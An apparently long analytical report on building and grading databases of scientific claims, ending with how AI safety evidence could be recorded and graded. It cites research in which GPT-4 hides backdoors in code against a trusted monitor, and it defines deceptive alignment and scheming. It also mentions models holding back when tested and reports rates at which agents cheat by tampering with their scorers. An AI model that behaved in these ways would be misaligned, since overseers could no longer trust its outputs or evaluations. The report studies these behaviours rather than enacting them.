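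Some users tried to remove the errors by discarding every relation that SemRep had extracted only once. *SemaTyP*, a method for finding new uses for drugs, cut its set from 39.1 million relations to 17.7 million this way. The filter removes one-off misreadings, but it also removes findings that only one paper has reported, and it keeps any error that SemRep repeats whenever the same wording appears.

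Researchers have used SemMedDB to look for drug interactions, suggest hypotheses, answer medical questions and collect contradictory claims. By April 2026, Database Commons, a catalogue of biological databases, had counted 193 citations of SemMedDB's original 2012 paper. SemMedDB also became a source for the Biomedical Data Translator, a US government platform that combines patient data, biological pathways and literature. Researchers used the platform to propose treatments for a five-year-old with a rare genetic disorder, and the child's quality of life improved significantly. It isn't clear how much SemMedDB contributed to that result.

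Most of these uses can tolerate errors. Someone looking for a new use for an old drug needs a few good leads and will test each one before giving it to patients. Judging whether a treatment works requires knowing the conditions and the size of the effect, which SemMedDB never recorded.

### Databases that people fill in

Other projects have relied on people to enter the claims. Around 2010, researchers proposed the nanopublication, a format that holds one assertion in machine-readable form, along with where it came from and who created the record. In the Open Research Knowledge Graph, run by the German National Library of Science and Technology, researchers can describe a paper's problem, method and results in fixed fields, so that readers can compare papers in a table.

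Both formats can hold more detail than SemMedDB's three-part records, but someone has to supply it. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong et al., 2025) notes that structured records of research scale poorly when they depend on manual curation. More than 10,000 papers on human-AI interaction appeared in 2025. If entering each one by hand took half an hour, that field alone would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three people working full time.

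Papers with Code required much less, since its leaderboards recorded the score a method achieved on a particular task and dataset, often a single number in a table. Coursera, citing one of the site's creators, reports that the site had more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards and 1,000 tasks, though those counts may be well out of date.

Meta shut the site down around 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, a page by a would-be successor. The old address began redirecting to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but nobody maintained the leaderboards or the interface programs used to query them. Users found no official explanation at the time, so the reason is uncertain.

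A Hugging Face employee who posts as nielz_r wrote in June 2026 that the site had gone unmaintained after Meta acquired it. He was rebuilding it with AI agents that read papers and generate leaderboards, and checking the results himself. So far he had covered only prominent papers he already knew had the best scores, which makes the checking manageable but leaves out most of the literature.

### SCORE tested confidence scores against replications

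SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) used a claim database to test whether people or machines could tell which findings to trust. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the program in 2019. Social Science Space's *DARPA Aims to Score Social and Behavioral Research* (2019) reported that DARPA asked for tools whose confidence scores would be at least as reliable as the best human ones.

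The programme took claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. Two teams collected forecasts from people about which claims would replicate, meaning that a new study would find the same pattern with statistical significance. Three other teams built automated forecasters, and hundreds of researchers carried out the replications. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the main results:

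- 49% of the 164 papers tested replicated, and the new effects were less than half as large as the original ones.
- The human forecasts were right 76% of the time with one method and 78% with the other.
- None of the three automated methods was consistently effective.

The human figures come from each method's best-performing measure, so they are somewhat inflated, but they are well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The machines therefore did not meet DARPA's target.

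A replication is also an imperfect reference standard. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalyzed SCORE's data and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether a finding replicated. So some forecasts counted as wrong may have been right, and not all of the 51% of papers that failed to replicate are false.

The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications, has since run a public competition for automated forecasts. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers scored them with the Brier score, which is the average of:

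(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim replicates and 0.81 if it doesn't. A team that knew nothing could score 0.25 by answering 0.5 every time, so a useful forecaster has to score lower than that. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner) reported the results of the last round in August 2026.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifth of claims |
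|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 percentage points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | About 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 32 points |

In the last round, 61% of the claims that forecasters ranked in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of those they ranked lowest. Such a ranking could help decide which claims to check first. The probabilities were less trustworthy, because the claims with the most confident forecasts replicated much less often than predicted. The comparison also uses each team's best model, chosen after the results were known, and the top fifth contains only about eight of the 41 claims.

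SCORE tested two other kinds of reliability. Researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74%. For another 100 papers, independent analysts analyzed the original data with methods they chose themselves, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. These measures were only weakly related to each other and to replication. A finding can pass one test and fail another, and a database that gave each claim a single confidence score would hide that.

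### Databases built by language models

Four recent projects have had language models extract the claims.

- AskChem covers chemistry. Yan, Martiniani and colleagues (2026), in *AskChem*, describe one program that reads abstracts in bulk and another that reads full papers for details such as limitations and surprising findings.
- The Atlas of Human-AI Interaction, in its 2026 version, covers experiments and surveys about how people use AI. A model first lists a paper's findings in nearly the original words, then turns them into claims with fixed fields.
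- Intern-Atlas covers AI research methods. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Atlas*, had a model read the text around each citation and decide whether one method extends, improves, replaces or merely mentions another.
- The longevity database covers human studies of ageing. Stučinskas and Jakaitienė (2026), in *Mapping Claims to Evidence in Ageing Research*, extracted claims from abstracts and graded them.

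| Database | Contents | Source papers | Accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskChem | 2.4 million claims | 147,000 | One of the researchers checked 148 links between claims |
| Atlas of Human-AI Interaction | 308,802 claims | 31,741 | No expert check of the claims yet |
| Intern-Atlas | 9.4 million links | 1.03 million | Comparison with 30 survey papers |
| Longevity database | 2,987 claims | 1,797 | A model compared claims with abstracts; no full comparison with human labels |

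The checks are small for databases of this size. Every AskChem claim has a quotation and a link to its paper, but Yan and colleagues state that this makes the claim traceable and doesn't prove that it interprets the source correctly. They checked links that mark one claim as supporting, extending or contradicting another. Of the 146 links that the checker could decide, 143 (98%) had the right type. This measures only precision. AskChem has about one link for every 14 claims, and the check doesn't measure how many contradictions have no link.

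Wu and colleagues compared Intern-Atlas with the histories of methods in 30 survey papers. It contained 91.0% of the methods, and for 89.7% of the relations between them it had a path from the earlier method to the later one. Of those paths, 92.0% had the right meaning, so Intern-Atlas correctly recovered roughly 83% of the relations (0.897 × 0.92). However, surveys mostly cover well-known methods, and a path can pass through several other methods. The comparison doesn't show what share of Intern-Atlas's 9.4 million links is wrong.

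#### What the filters remove

The longevity database illustrates how much can disappear between the literature and the finished records. Stučinskas and Jakaitienė began with 108,431 PubMed records.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Records found by the search | 108,431 |
| Abstracts that a small model judged relevant | 28,721 |
| Claims that GPT-5.2 extracted from them | 62,791 |
| Claims left after the first filters | 12,565 |
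| Claims in the final database | 2,987 |
| Distinct pairs of factor and outcome | 2,641 |

Of the 2,641 pairs, such as resistance training and grip strength, 91.9% rest on a single study. Stučinskas and Jakaitienė take this as a sign that researchers have not yet replicated most findings on ageing. But the high percentage must be partly due to the filters, which removed 95% of the extracted claims, and to the fine distinctions among 879 outcomes.

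The filters also kept only claims with a direction and statistical support. If one trial found that a supplement improved memory and two found no effect, the database could contain only the first. The user would see a positive result without learning that two other teams had failed to repeat it. This resembles publication bias, except that the database's builders introduce it.

Each claim has a grade from A to D, based on a score out of 100. How closely the outcome relates to survival or everyday health counts for 30% of the score, and study design counts for 25%. Sample size counts for 5%, so a trial of 20 people would lose at most five points for its size. Stučinskas and Jakaitienė set the boundaries between grades by hand after looking at the distribution of scores, and did not test whether higher-graded claims hold up better.

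#### What study details add

The Atlas also has many claims with little support. Its typical link between two specific concepts rests on one paper. The most common link, that transparency affects trust, has 121 claims from 116 papers. The Atlas records the design of each study, and this information changes how a reader would judge those claims.

| Type of study | Claims | Trust rose | Trust fell | No effect |
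|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation without controls | 103 | 94 | 7 | 2 |
| Controlled experiment | 14 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Transparency increased trust only a little more than half the time in controlled experiments, but a user who counted all the claims would conclude that it nearly always does. A simple list of search results would not have shown this difference. Still, fourteen claims are too few to settle the question, and several can come from the same paper.

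Even this record loses information. One paper in the Atlas found that people's intention to use a system rose with transparency up to a point and then fell. A database field that allows only "increases", "decreases" or "no effect" can't represent that result.

### Are they better than ordinary search?

The evidence for claim databases differs by use, and few tests compare a database with an ordinary search of the same papers.

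**Answering questions.** Yan and colleagues asked five systems 30 chemistry questions that took several papers to answer. The systems were GPT-5.5 alone, GPT-5.5 with AskChem, GPT-5.5 with a literature tool called Paperclip, an AI research agent from Edison Scientific, and Google's NotebookLM.

| System | Cited papers that exist | Citations per answer | Relevance of papers, 0 to 3 | Score for numerical detail with a citation |
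|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 88.3% | 9.6 | 1.66 | 8.1 |
| With AskChem | 100% | 18.1 | 2.15 | 5.9 |
| With Paperclip | 100% | 7.5 | 1.72 | 0.5 |
| Edison Scientific | 99.1% | 10.7 | 2.07 | 29.2 |
| NotebookLM | 93.7% | 7.9 | 1.84 | 0.1 |

AskChem and Paperclip both eliminated invented references, so this benefit may come from looking up papers rather than from storing claims. Edison Scientific's agent gave about five times as much numerical detail as AskChem. The test measured whether the cited papers existed and were relevant, not whether the answers were correct.

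**Finding papers.** AskChem had the highest average relevance in that test, which is a modest point in its favour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe a case where searching the Atlas's claims missed a relevant study. The search was for evidence on AI tutoring for low-income children. The query "low-income student" returned one claim, from an audit of invented student profiles. A separate search for papers found a study of a tutoring tool in which 67% of the students were economically disadvantaged. The claim search missed it because the extractor had not recorded its population as "low-income student".

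Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked ten researchers and students to summarise the evidence on two questions. Five used the Atlas and five used their usual tools. Two experts rated the summaries without knowing which tools the writers had used. The Atlas group averaged 3.03 out of 5, and the other group averaged 2.87. The largest difference was in coverage (2.85 against 2.50), while scores for structure were about the same. With only five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the team does not claim otherwise. The Atlas users also had only five minutes to learn the system.

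**Spotting contradictions.** A database can put conflicting claims side by side, but none of these projects measured whether this helps users find more real conflicts. Some of AskChem's 30 questions were about contradictions, but they had no separate score. One Atlas user who came across conflicting findings wondered whether the papers disagreed or the system had made a mistake. This task may not require a stored database. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a test in which PaperQA2, an AI assistant that searches papers directly, detected contradictions at least as well as experts.

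**Suggesting research ideas.** Intern-Atlas has the clearest measured advantage over ordinary search. Ten AI researchers who had PhDs or were working towards them supplied 100 research questions. A model proposed ideas for each question, using background knowledge from Intern-Atlas, other scholarly databases, or a keyword search of the papers Intern-Atlas covers. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the Intern-Atlas ideas to the keyword-search ideas 81% of the time. They judged only the proposals, so the result doesn't show that the ideas would have worked. Wu and colleagues also report higher automatic scores for the Intern-Atlas ideas, but the scoring program itself relied on Intern-Atlas.

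**Grading evidence.** Of these projects, only SCORE tested its grades against new studies, and its human forecasters did better than its automated ones. The later competition suggests that automated forecasts have improved, but not consistently enough to replace careful reading.

### Why projects stop

NLM stopped maintaining SemMedDB on 31 December 2024, after about twelve years. Its download page gives no reason, but SemRep's developers had already described how much work it took. They wrote and refined the rules by hand, and when they added a rule to catch missing relations, it sometimes produced so many false ones that they had to switch it off.

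The medical vocabulary made the work harder. It contained more than four million concepts by 2019, and matching phrases to it caused 27% of SemRep's errors, more than any other step. Its publishers also kept releasing new versions, and SemRep's developers had to update their test sentences each time, or correct answers could count as wrong.

Language models take over much of this work. The Atlas has no fixed vocabulary. A model compares each new phrase with the eight most similar concepts already stored, then either adds it to one of them or creates a new concept. This process merged 54 names for a chatbot built on a language model, but it still leaves near-duplicates. Two of the five most common relationships in the Atlas link ease of use to "behavioral intention" and to "intention to use", which many researchers treat as the same thing. A user who searched for one would miss much of the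 evidence filed under the other.

Even if extraction becomes cheaper, a claim database still needs someone to check its results and someone to host it. The original Papers with Code depended on one company to keep it running, and the revived version depended, at least at first, on one person to verify its results. SCORE had funding for a fixed programme. When its results came out in 2026, the papers it had assessed were eight to 17 years old.

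Open data can limit the damage when a project ends. The data from Papers with Code are still public, so successors can build on them. NCATS Translator's *SemMedDB Minimal Reference Ingest Guide (RIG)* describes how the project takes in a processed subset of SemMedDB. AskChem has released its code and a copy of its database under licences that let others continue the work. Old versions are easier to lose. When NLM posted the final SemMedDB, it deleted four earlier versions, so a researcher who wants to repeat an analysis based on one of them has to find someone who kept a copy.

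## What has machine reading of AI safety research produced so far?

Most projects that read AI safety research by machine find the relevant papers and label them by topic, but leave users to extract the claims themselves. A few go further. A graph of AI security research records individual findings with quotations, and a wiki written by language models gives percentages for how well each safety method works. Their makers differed widely in how thoroughly they checked the results.

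### Collections of papers

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, made an early collection of work on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It contains 707 preprints, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, and a range of blogs, books, newsletters and transcripts, but no claims extracted from them.

The team suspected that it had missed recent preprints. To find more, it trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers it already had from other papers that they cited. Given one of each, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may understate its accuracy, because some of the cited papers could have been alignment research that the team had overlooked. The team then ran the classifier on the AI section of a preprint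 server and added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number it had started with. Some of these probably don't belong, given the classifier's accuracy.

In 2026, a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety had Claude build a more detailed catalogue. Claude first found about 350 papers by searching for AI safety papers and existing lists of them. The former trader then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety. The catalogue now has close to 4,000 papers, nearly all from 2020 or later. Each entry has a summary, topic tags, the authors and the year, and users can search for the datasets that papers released.

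The database is meant to shorten each paper enough that a model working on a specific problem can look through every entry and choose which papers to read. Its maker used it this way to find datasets for a project on political bias in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Errors do little harm here, since a wrong tag makes the user spend a few minutes on an irrelevant paper.

Claude also scored each paper for novelty, applicability and the computing power it required. The maker said of these scores, "I wouldn't put too much stock into them," and reported no accuracy test for the scores, summaries or tags. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about 70% of the reading and the more expensive Opus 4.6 did the rest, so the entries may not be consistent with each other.

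The method of collection also left gaps. Forum posts seldom have formal reference lists, so the database underrepresents them, as its maker acknowledges. Papers can cite only earlier work, so a paper from 2020 had few of the original 350 to cite. Readers soon noticed that the database also lacked two articles from a website where Anthropic's researchers publish work on the inner workings of models, and that it had nothing from Distill, an online journal on the same subject.

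Some readers objected to the categories. One wanted to split the adversarial robustness tag into attacks that require access to a model's internals and attacks that don't. Another warned that making today's models behave well is a different problem from aligning a system far more capable than people, and that any model using the database should be told which problem a paper addresses. Confusing the two would be serious if the entries were claims, because a result about current chatbots could appear as evidence about superintelligence.

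Several readers suggested adding forum posts from the 2022 collection, which volunteers have since extended. One of the collection's maintainers replied that the public copy was out of date and admitted to being "the main bottleneck" to updating it.

### Counting safety papers at conferences

Another 2026 project used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify every paper accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. Based on titles and abstracts, the model labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety. The other labels were truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities.

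| Year | Share labelled AI safety | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The team revised its instructions to the model until the labels seemed fair, but it reported no comparison with human labels. It published the model's reasoning for each paper, so a user can check any label.

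Even if all nine of the 2019 safety labels were wrong, the model would have mislabelled only 0.33% of that year's papers. At the same rate, about 40 of the 999 safety labels in 2026 would be wrong, far too few to explain the increase.

Missed papers are a bigger problem for the team's reported 25-fold growth. Researchers described their work differently in 2019, and a model looking for today's terms could miss some of it. If it missed nine papers that year and none in 2026, the actual growth would be about 12-fold. The rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is more reliable because it is based on larger numbers and the vocabulary changed less over that period.

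The model also put each safety paper in one of 17 subfields. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had the most papers, with 657. AI control, which designs safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them, had only nine. Papers in other subfields may also have evidence about control, because each paper has a single label. For example, a study of how to monitor an untrusted model may be among the 53 papers on monitoring. The tracker also leaves out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts, where much of the work on newer topics appears. Its makers describe it as a picture of how safety enters mainstream AI research, not of the whole field.

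The team wanted to score how much each paper matters for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe), but decided against it after finding that language models judged this poorly and people sometimes contradicted each other.

### A graph that requires a quotation

*A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (2026) comes much closer to a claim database. The researchers processed 780 papers on attacks against AI models and defences against them. Their system extracts a fixed set of relations, such as "mitigates", which links a defence to an attack it reduces. It stores a relation only if it can attach a supporting quotation from the same paper. When one paper reports that a defence stops an attack and another reports that the attack bypasses the defence, the graph keeps both claims.

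Experts checked a set of 600 candidate relations. Precision was 92% and F1 was 0.84, which together imply a recall of about 77%:

recall = (F1 × precision) / (2 × precision − F1) = (0.84 × 0.92) / (1.84 − 0.84) = 0.77

Recall over whole papers is probably lower, because the experts judged a pool of proposed relations, and a relation outside that pool could not count as missed. The main benefit of the quotation rule was fewer unsupported links. It hardly changed the overall score, since a simpler method that gave a model a structured prompt reached an F1 of 0.83.

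These are good results by the standards of the databases in chemistry and medicine. The subject makes extraction easier, because papers on attacks and defences tend to name both and report whether the defence worked, which fits a record with two names and a relation.

The researchers also used the graph to measure how well defences cover the known attacks. For 73% of the attacks, the graph has at least one defence with a verified claim of success and no conflicting claim. This is weak evidence of good coverage, because versions of the graph with randomised links scored only 13 to 17 percentage points lower. A defence can also lack conflicting claims because nobody has tried to break it. The measure is more useful for finding attacks with no verified defence, which might deserve more research.

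In another test, the researchers hid the known defence for some attacks and had the system suggest one. Its first suggestion was correct 39% of the time, about twice the rate of the best text-only method. Each suggestion came with quotations, so a security engineer could discard the bad ones fairly quickly.

### The case for mapping arguments

Debates about AI policy depend on arguments and predictions as well as experimental results, and some people want to map the arguments and predictions too. *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a prototype graph that its author built by hand. The points in the graph are policy proposals, claims, research questions and factors in the world, and the lines between them show how they relate.

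The author begins by arguing that researchers learn many things that don't fit in an article, and that some never publish at all. The replies to an argument may be scattered over a dozen papers, none of them mainly about it. Readers can't easily tell whether a paper has presented the opposing side fairly. When two authors do debate in print, they exchange long essays instead of answering each other point by point.

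The post gives the example of a researcher studying whether the United States should require AI developers to make their models interpretable. The answer depends partly on competition with China, which the researcher knows little about. With a graph that others had already filled in, the researcher could look up the main considerations and open questions and see what supports or opposes each claim. The author thought this could plausibly cut the time a literature review takes by more than half.

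Nobody has tested that estimate. The closest evidence is the small trial of the Atlas of Human-AI Interaction, which looked at the quality of people's summaries, not the time they took.

The author gave up the project after a month or two, when the Long-Term Future Fund rejected a funding request. One commenter called this a wise decision, writing that knowledge representation and similar tools had "consumed many years of brilliant lives", with usually marginal results. The commenter gave no examples, but SemMedDB and Papers with Code both show how hard it is to keep such a project going.

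Language models partly weaken this objection, because they could now do much of the work of filling in the graph, for which the author had imagined a team of about 20 junior researchers and interns. But people may not read the entries, even if they are easier to produce. The author also worried that similar projects would attract too few contributors because they asked for numerical estimates from the start. The author therefore planned to begin with ideas and arguments and add numbers later.

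### The Longterm Wiki and its percentages

The Longterm Wiki, written entirely by language models, emphasises numbers much more. It covers AI risk and related subjects from roughly the viewpoint of longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present actions on the far future. Its maker relies mostly on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and says a basic page costs $3 to $6. The wiki is an example of what a model produces when asked to synthesise a field and put figures on everything.

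One page, *Intervention Effectiveness Matrix*, estimates how much each safety method reduces each risk. These are some of its entries:

| Method | Reduction in deceptive alignment | Reduction in scheming | Evidence quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 40% | 35% | Medium |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | 10% | 5% | High |
| AI control | 70% | 75% | Low |

Deceptive alignment means a model seems to share its developers' goals during training but pursues different goals once it is in use. Scheming is a broader term for strategic deception by a model.

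The 40% figure for interpretability links to Anthropic's 2024 study *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The study found patterns inside a Claude model that correspond to concepts, including some related to deception, and showed that strengthening a pattern changed the model's behaviour. It did not compare how often deceptive alignment occurs with and without interpretability, so the 40% can't have come from its results.

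For the 75% for AI control, the wiki page cites a 2023 paper by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues. They had GPT-4 write programs and try to hide backdoors in them, then tested how well a weaker but trusted model, with a small amount of human checking, could stop the backdoors from getting through. The experiments measured something relevant, but only for one kind of coding task, and they didn't measure a reduction in scheming. Control is meant to limit the damage a scheming model can do, not to make scheming less common, as the page itself explains. Another table on the page gives control a risk reduction of 20% to 40% and calls it "theoretical, untested".

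Neither percentage is therefore a measurement, and both are most likely estimates by Claude. The wiki's maker warned in the announcement that Claude estimates many of the percentages and letter grades, and that one without a citation "might well be a guess by Claude". The maker also described the project as "early & experimental". But both of these percentages have a citation beside them, so a reader who followed the maker's advice would take them for findings.

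The evidence ratings add to the confusion. RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, gets a "high" rating for evidence because of a well-known OpenAI paper. That paper is good evidence that people prefer the answers of models trained this way. But the rating applies to the whole row, including the claim that RLHF reduces scheming by 5%, and the paper has no bearing on that claim.

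Some of the page's other figures are calculated, and many of these are wrong. The page estimates that interpretability research costs $12 million a year and reduces risk by 15% to 30%. Dividing the cost by the reduction gives $0.4 million to $0.8 million for each percentage point, but the page's table lists $1.7 million to $3.5 million. Each of the table's six rows has at least one figure that doesn't follow from the others. The page uses the table to argue that interpretability and control offer the best return, and recommends moving more than $100 million a year from RLHF to them.

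An early copy of the page has the same percentages as a later version but includes a list of unfinished work. The sections on quantitative analysis and limitations still had placeholders. A note above them rates the page's quality at 73 but adds that its "structure suggests 100". A rating based on structure would be higher for a page with tables and headings, regardless of the numbers in them.

The maker also suggests that people ask their own language model to summarise the relevant parts of the wiki. The summary may well repeat the 75% figure without the warning about guesses.

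### Can models judge safety research?

Grading the evidence in a claim database, as well as recording it, would require better judgement than this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a related skill, telling which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. To get clear answers, the team kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. The team also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

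The filtering was necessary because the experts' first opinions hardly agreed.

| Preferences compared with those of other researchers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All preferences, before discussion | 53% |
| Strongly confident preferences, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

The 77% is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. The team took one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the original rater, then compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

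The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score from 40% to 60%, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Even Fable 5's result could be partly luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would typically score close to 60%. One reason to think Fable 5 has some real ability is that its score rose from 48% to 60% with more time to reason, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

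Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, although they were instructed not to. This reduced accuracy most when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did far worse than chance on the other 18.

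Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models wrote out little reasoning and could not search the web. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more often, and with web search, a model might have noticed that someone had already tried an idea.

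Choosing between proposals also differs from grading finished evidence. A proposal has no results, so the judge has to predict whether the method will work and whether the answer will matter. Someone grading a finished study can see the sample, the comparison and the numbers, and can answer narrow questions about each. A model that does badly on TASTE might therefore still notice that an experiment had no control group. TASTE is more relevant to scores for novelty or importance, such as those Claude gave papers in the 2026 database.

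Experts could disagree about the grades in a test of evidence grading in AI safety, as they did about risk-of-bias ratings in tests in medicine. Discussion and filtering reduce this disagreement, but filtering also removes the close cases, where users would most want help.

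## What makes AI safety evidence hard to record and grade?

Medical researchers designed GRADE for studies that compare treatments in groups of patients. Evidence in AI safety takes more forms. A company reports its new model's score on a set of tasks, with no control group. A research team trains a small model and describes how its behaviour changed, but the experiment may consist of one run. A forum user argues that a safeguard will fail once models become more capable, and may offer no data.

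GRADE's starting levels favour randomised trials, so they fit AI safety evidence poorly. An experimenter can run one AI model thousands of times with and without a safeguard, which is a cleaner comparison than most trials achieve. Many benchmark results, however, aren't comparisons. GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating transfer more easily, although assessing each one requires new questions.

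### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its score is good evidence only if the tasks represent the ability or behaviour in question, a property called construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

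| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% of papers |
| Used a definition that people contest | 47.8% of the definitions |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% of papers |
| Compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of papers |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% of papers |

Only about 41% of the papers had a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522). Tests of alignment made up 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 benchmarks, and their definitions were often contested. People disagree about what counts as "harmlessness", for example, so two benchmarks with that word in their titles may measure different behaviour. If a database filed both under one heading, users might combine results that aren't comparable.

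Even this review is easy to record wrongly. Its results section gives 47.8% as a share of the definitions (about 37% of all the benchmarks), but its recommendations give the same figure as a share of the benchmarks. An extractor could copy either version and support it with an exact quotation.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, which is a useful standard for reporting new benchmarks. Among other things, it asks designers to:

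- define what they are measuring and state what they leave out;
- check whether a required answer format affects the scores;
- choose tasks that represent the whole range they care about;
- report any reuse of older tests, and compare the results.

A claim database could make each of these a field, with "not reported" as a permitted answer. Graders would still disagree about some of them. When two of the experts coded the same 46 papers, their average kappa was 0.52, calculated on the assumption that coders answering at random would choose each possible answer equally often. The checklist is also for people who create benchmarks, so a record of one model's score needs further details, such as the model version, the available tools, the budget and the number of attempts.

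*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies a more direct check to 56 benchmarks. If two tests measure the same thing, models' scores on them should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. A database that already held many models' scores could run this kind of check itself.

### Risk of bias

A test overstates a model's ability if the model saw the answers during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports this problem in a widely used set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, all three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the task in some cases. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting that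 the task description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

This is good evidence that the scores are too high, but it doesn't show by how much, so a grader could lower the rating but not correct the scores.

Model judges are another source of bias. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, tried replacing the graders with an AI agent. It adjusted this judge until its scores matched the human ones on four earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results:

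| Models | Accepted by human graders | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its scores could support a claim that one model did better than another, but a claim that a model completed 18% of the projects would be badly wrong. One likely reason for the high scores is that good-looking work can hide a failure. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and a judge had to open the separate 3D model to see how crude that model was. A judge that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, so a record should name the judge and the models it was validated on.

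Human graders need checking too. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that its graders agreed more than 94% of the time. However, two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree on about 95% of them (0.975² + 0.025²), so the 94% doesn't show whether the graders agreed on which projects succeeded.

Much of the evidence also comes from companies that test their own products. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a set of scores partly because the companies had not reported them themselves. This conflict of interest resembles industry sponsorship of drug trials, but a company's own findings don't always favour it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity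 evaluations. A record should show who ran a test, who graded it and who decided to publish it, so that users can judge the conflict of interest.

In safety research, a low score can be misleading. Someone who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous can get a reassuring result by giving it poor tools or too little time. Models might also hold back when they recognise a test, a possibility that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses in one section. A grader therefore needs to ask how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, a question with no close equivalent in drug trials.

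### Inconsistency

Results often differ between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker in December 2026 that measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The average of these rates is 31.8%, which describes neither model. As with the surgery on neck arteries, a reviewer would report the two rates separately without lowering the rating, because the choice of model explains the difference. The rating should drop for the claim "AI agents rarely cheat", because that claim covers both models.

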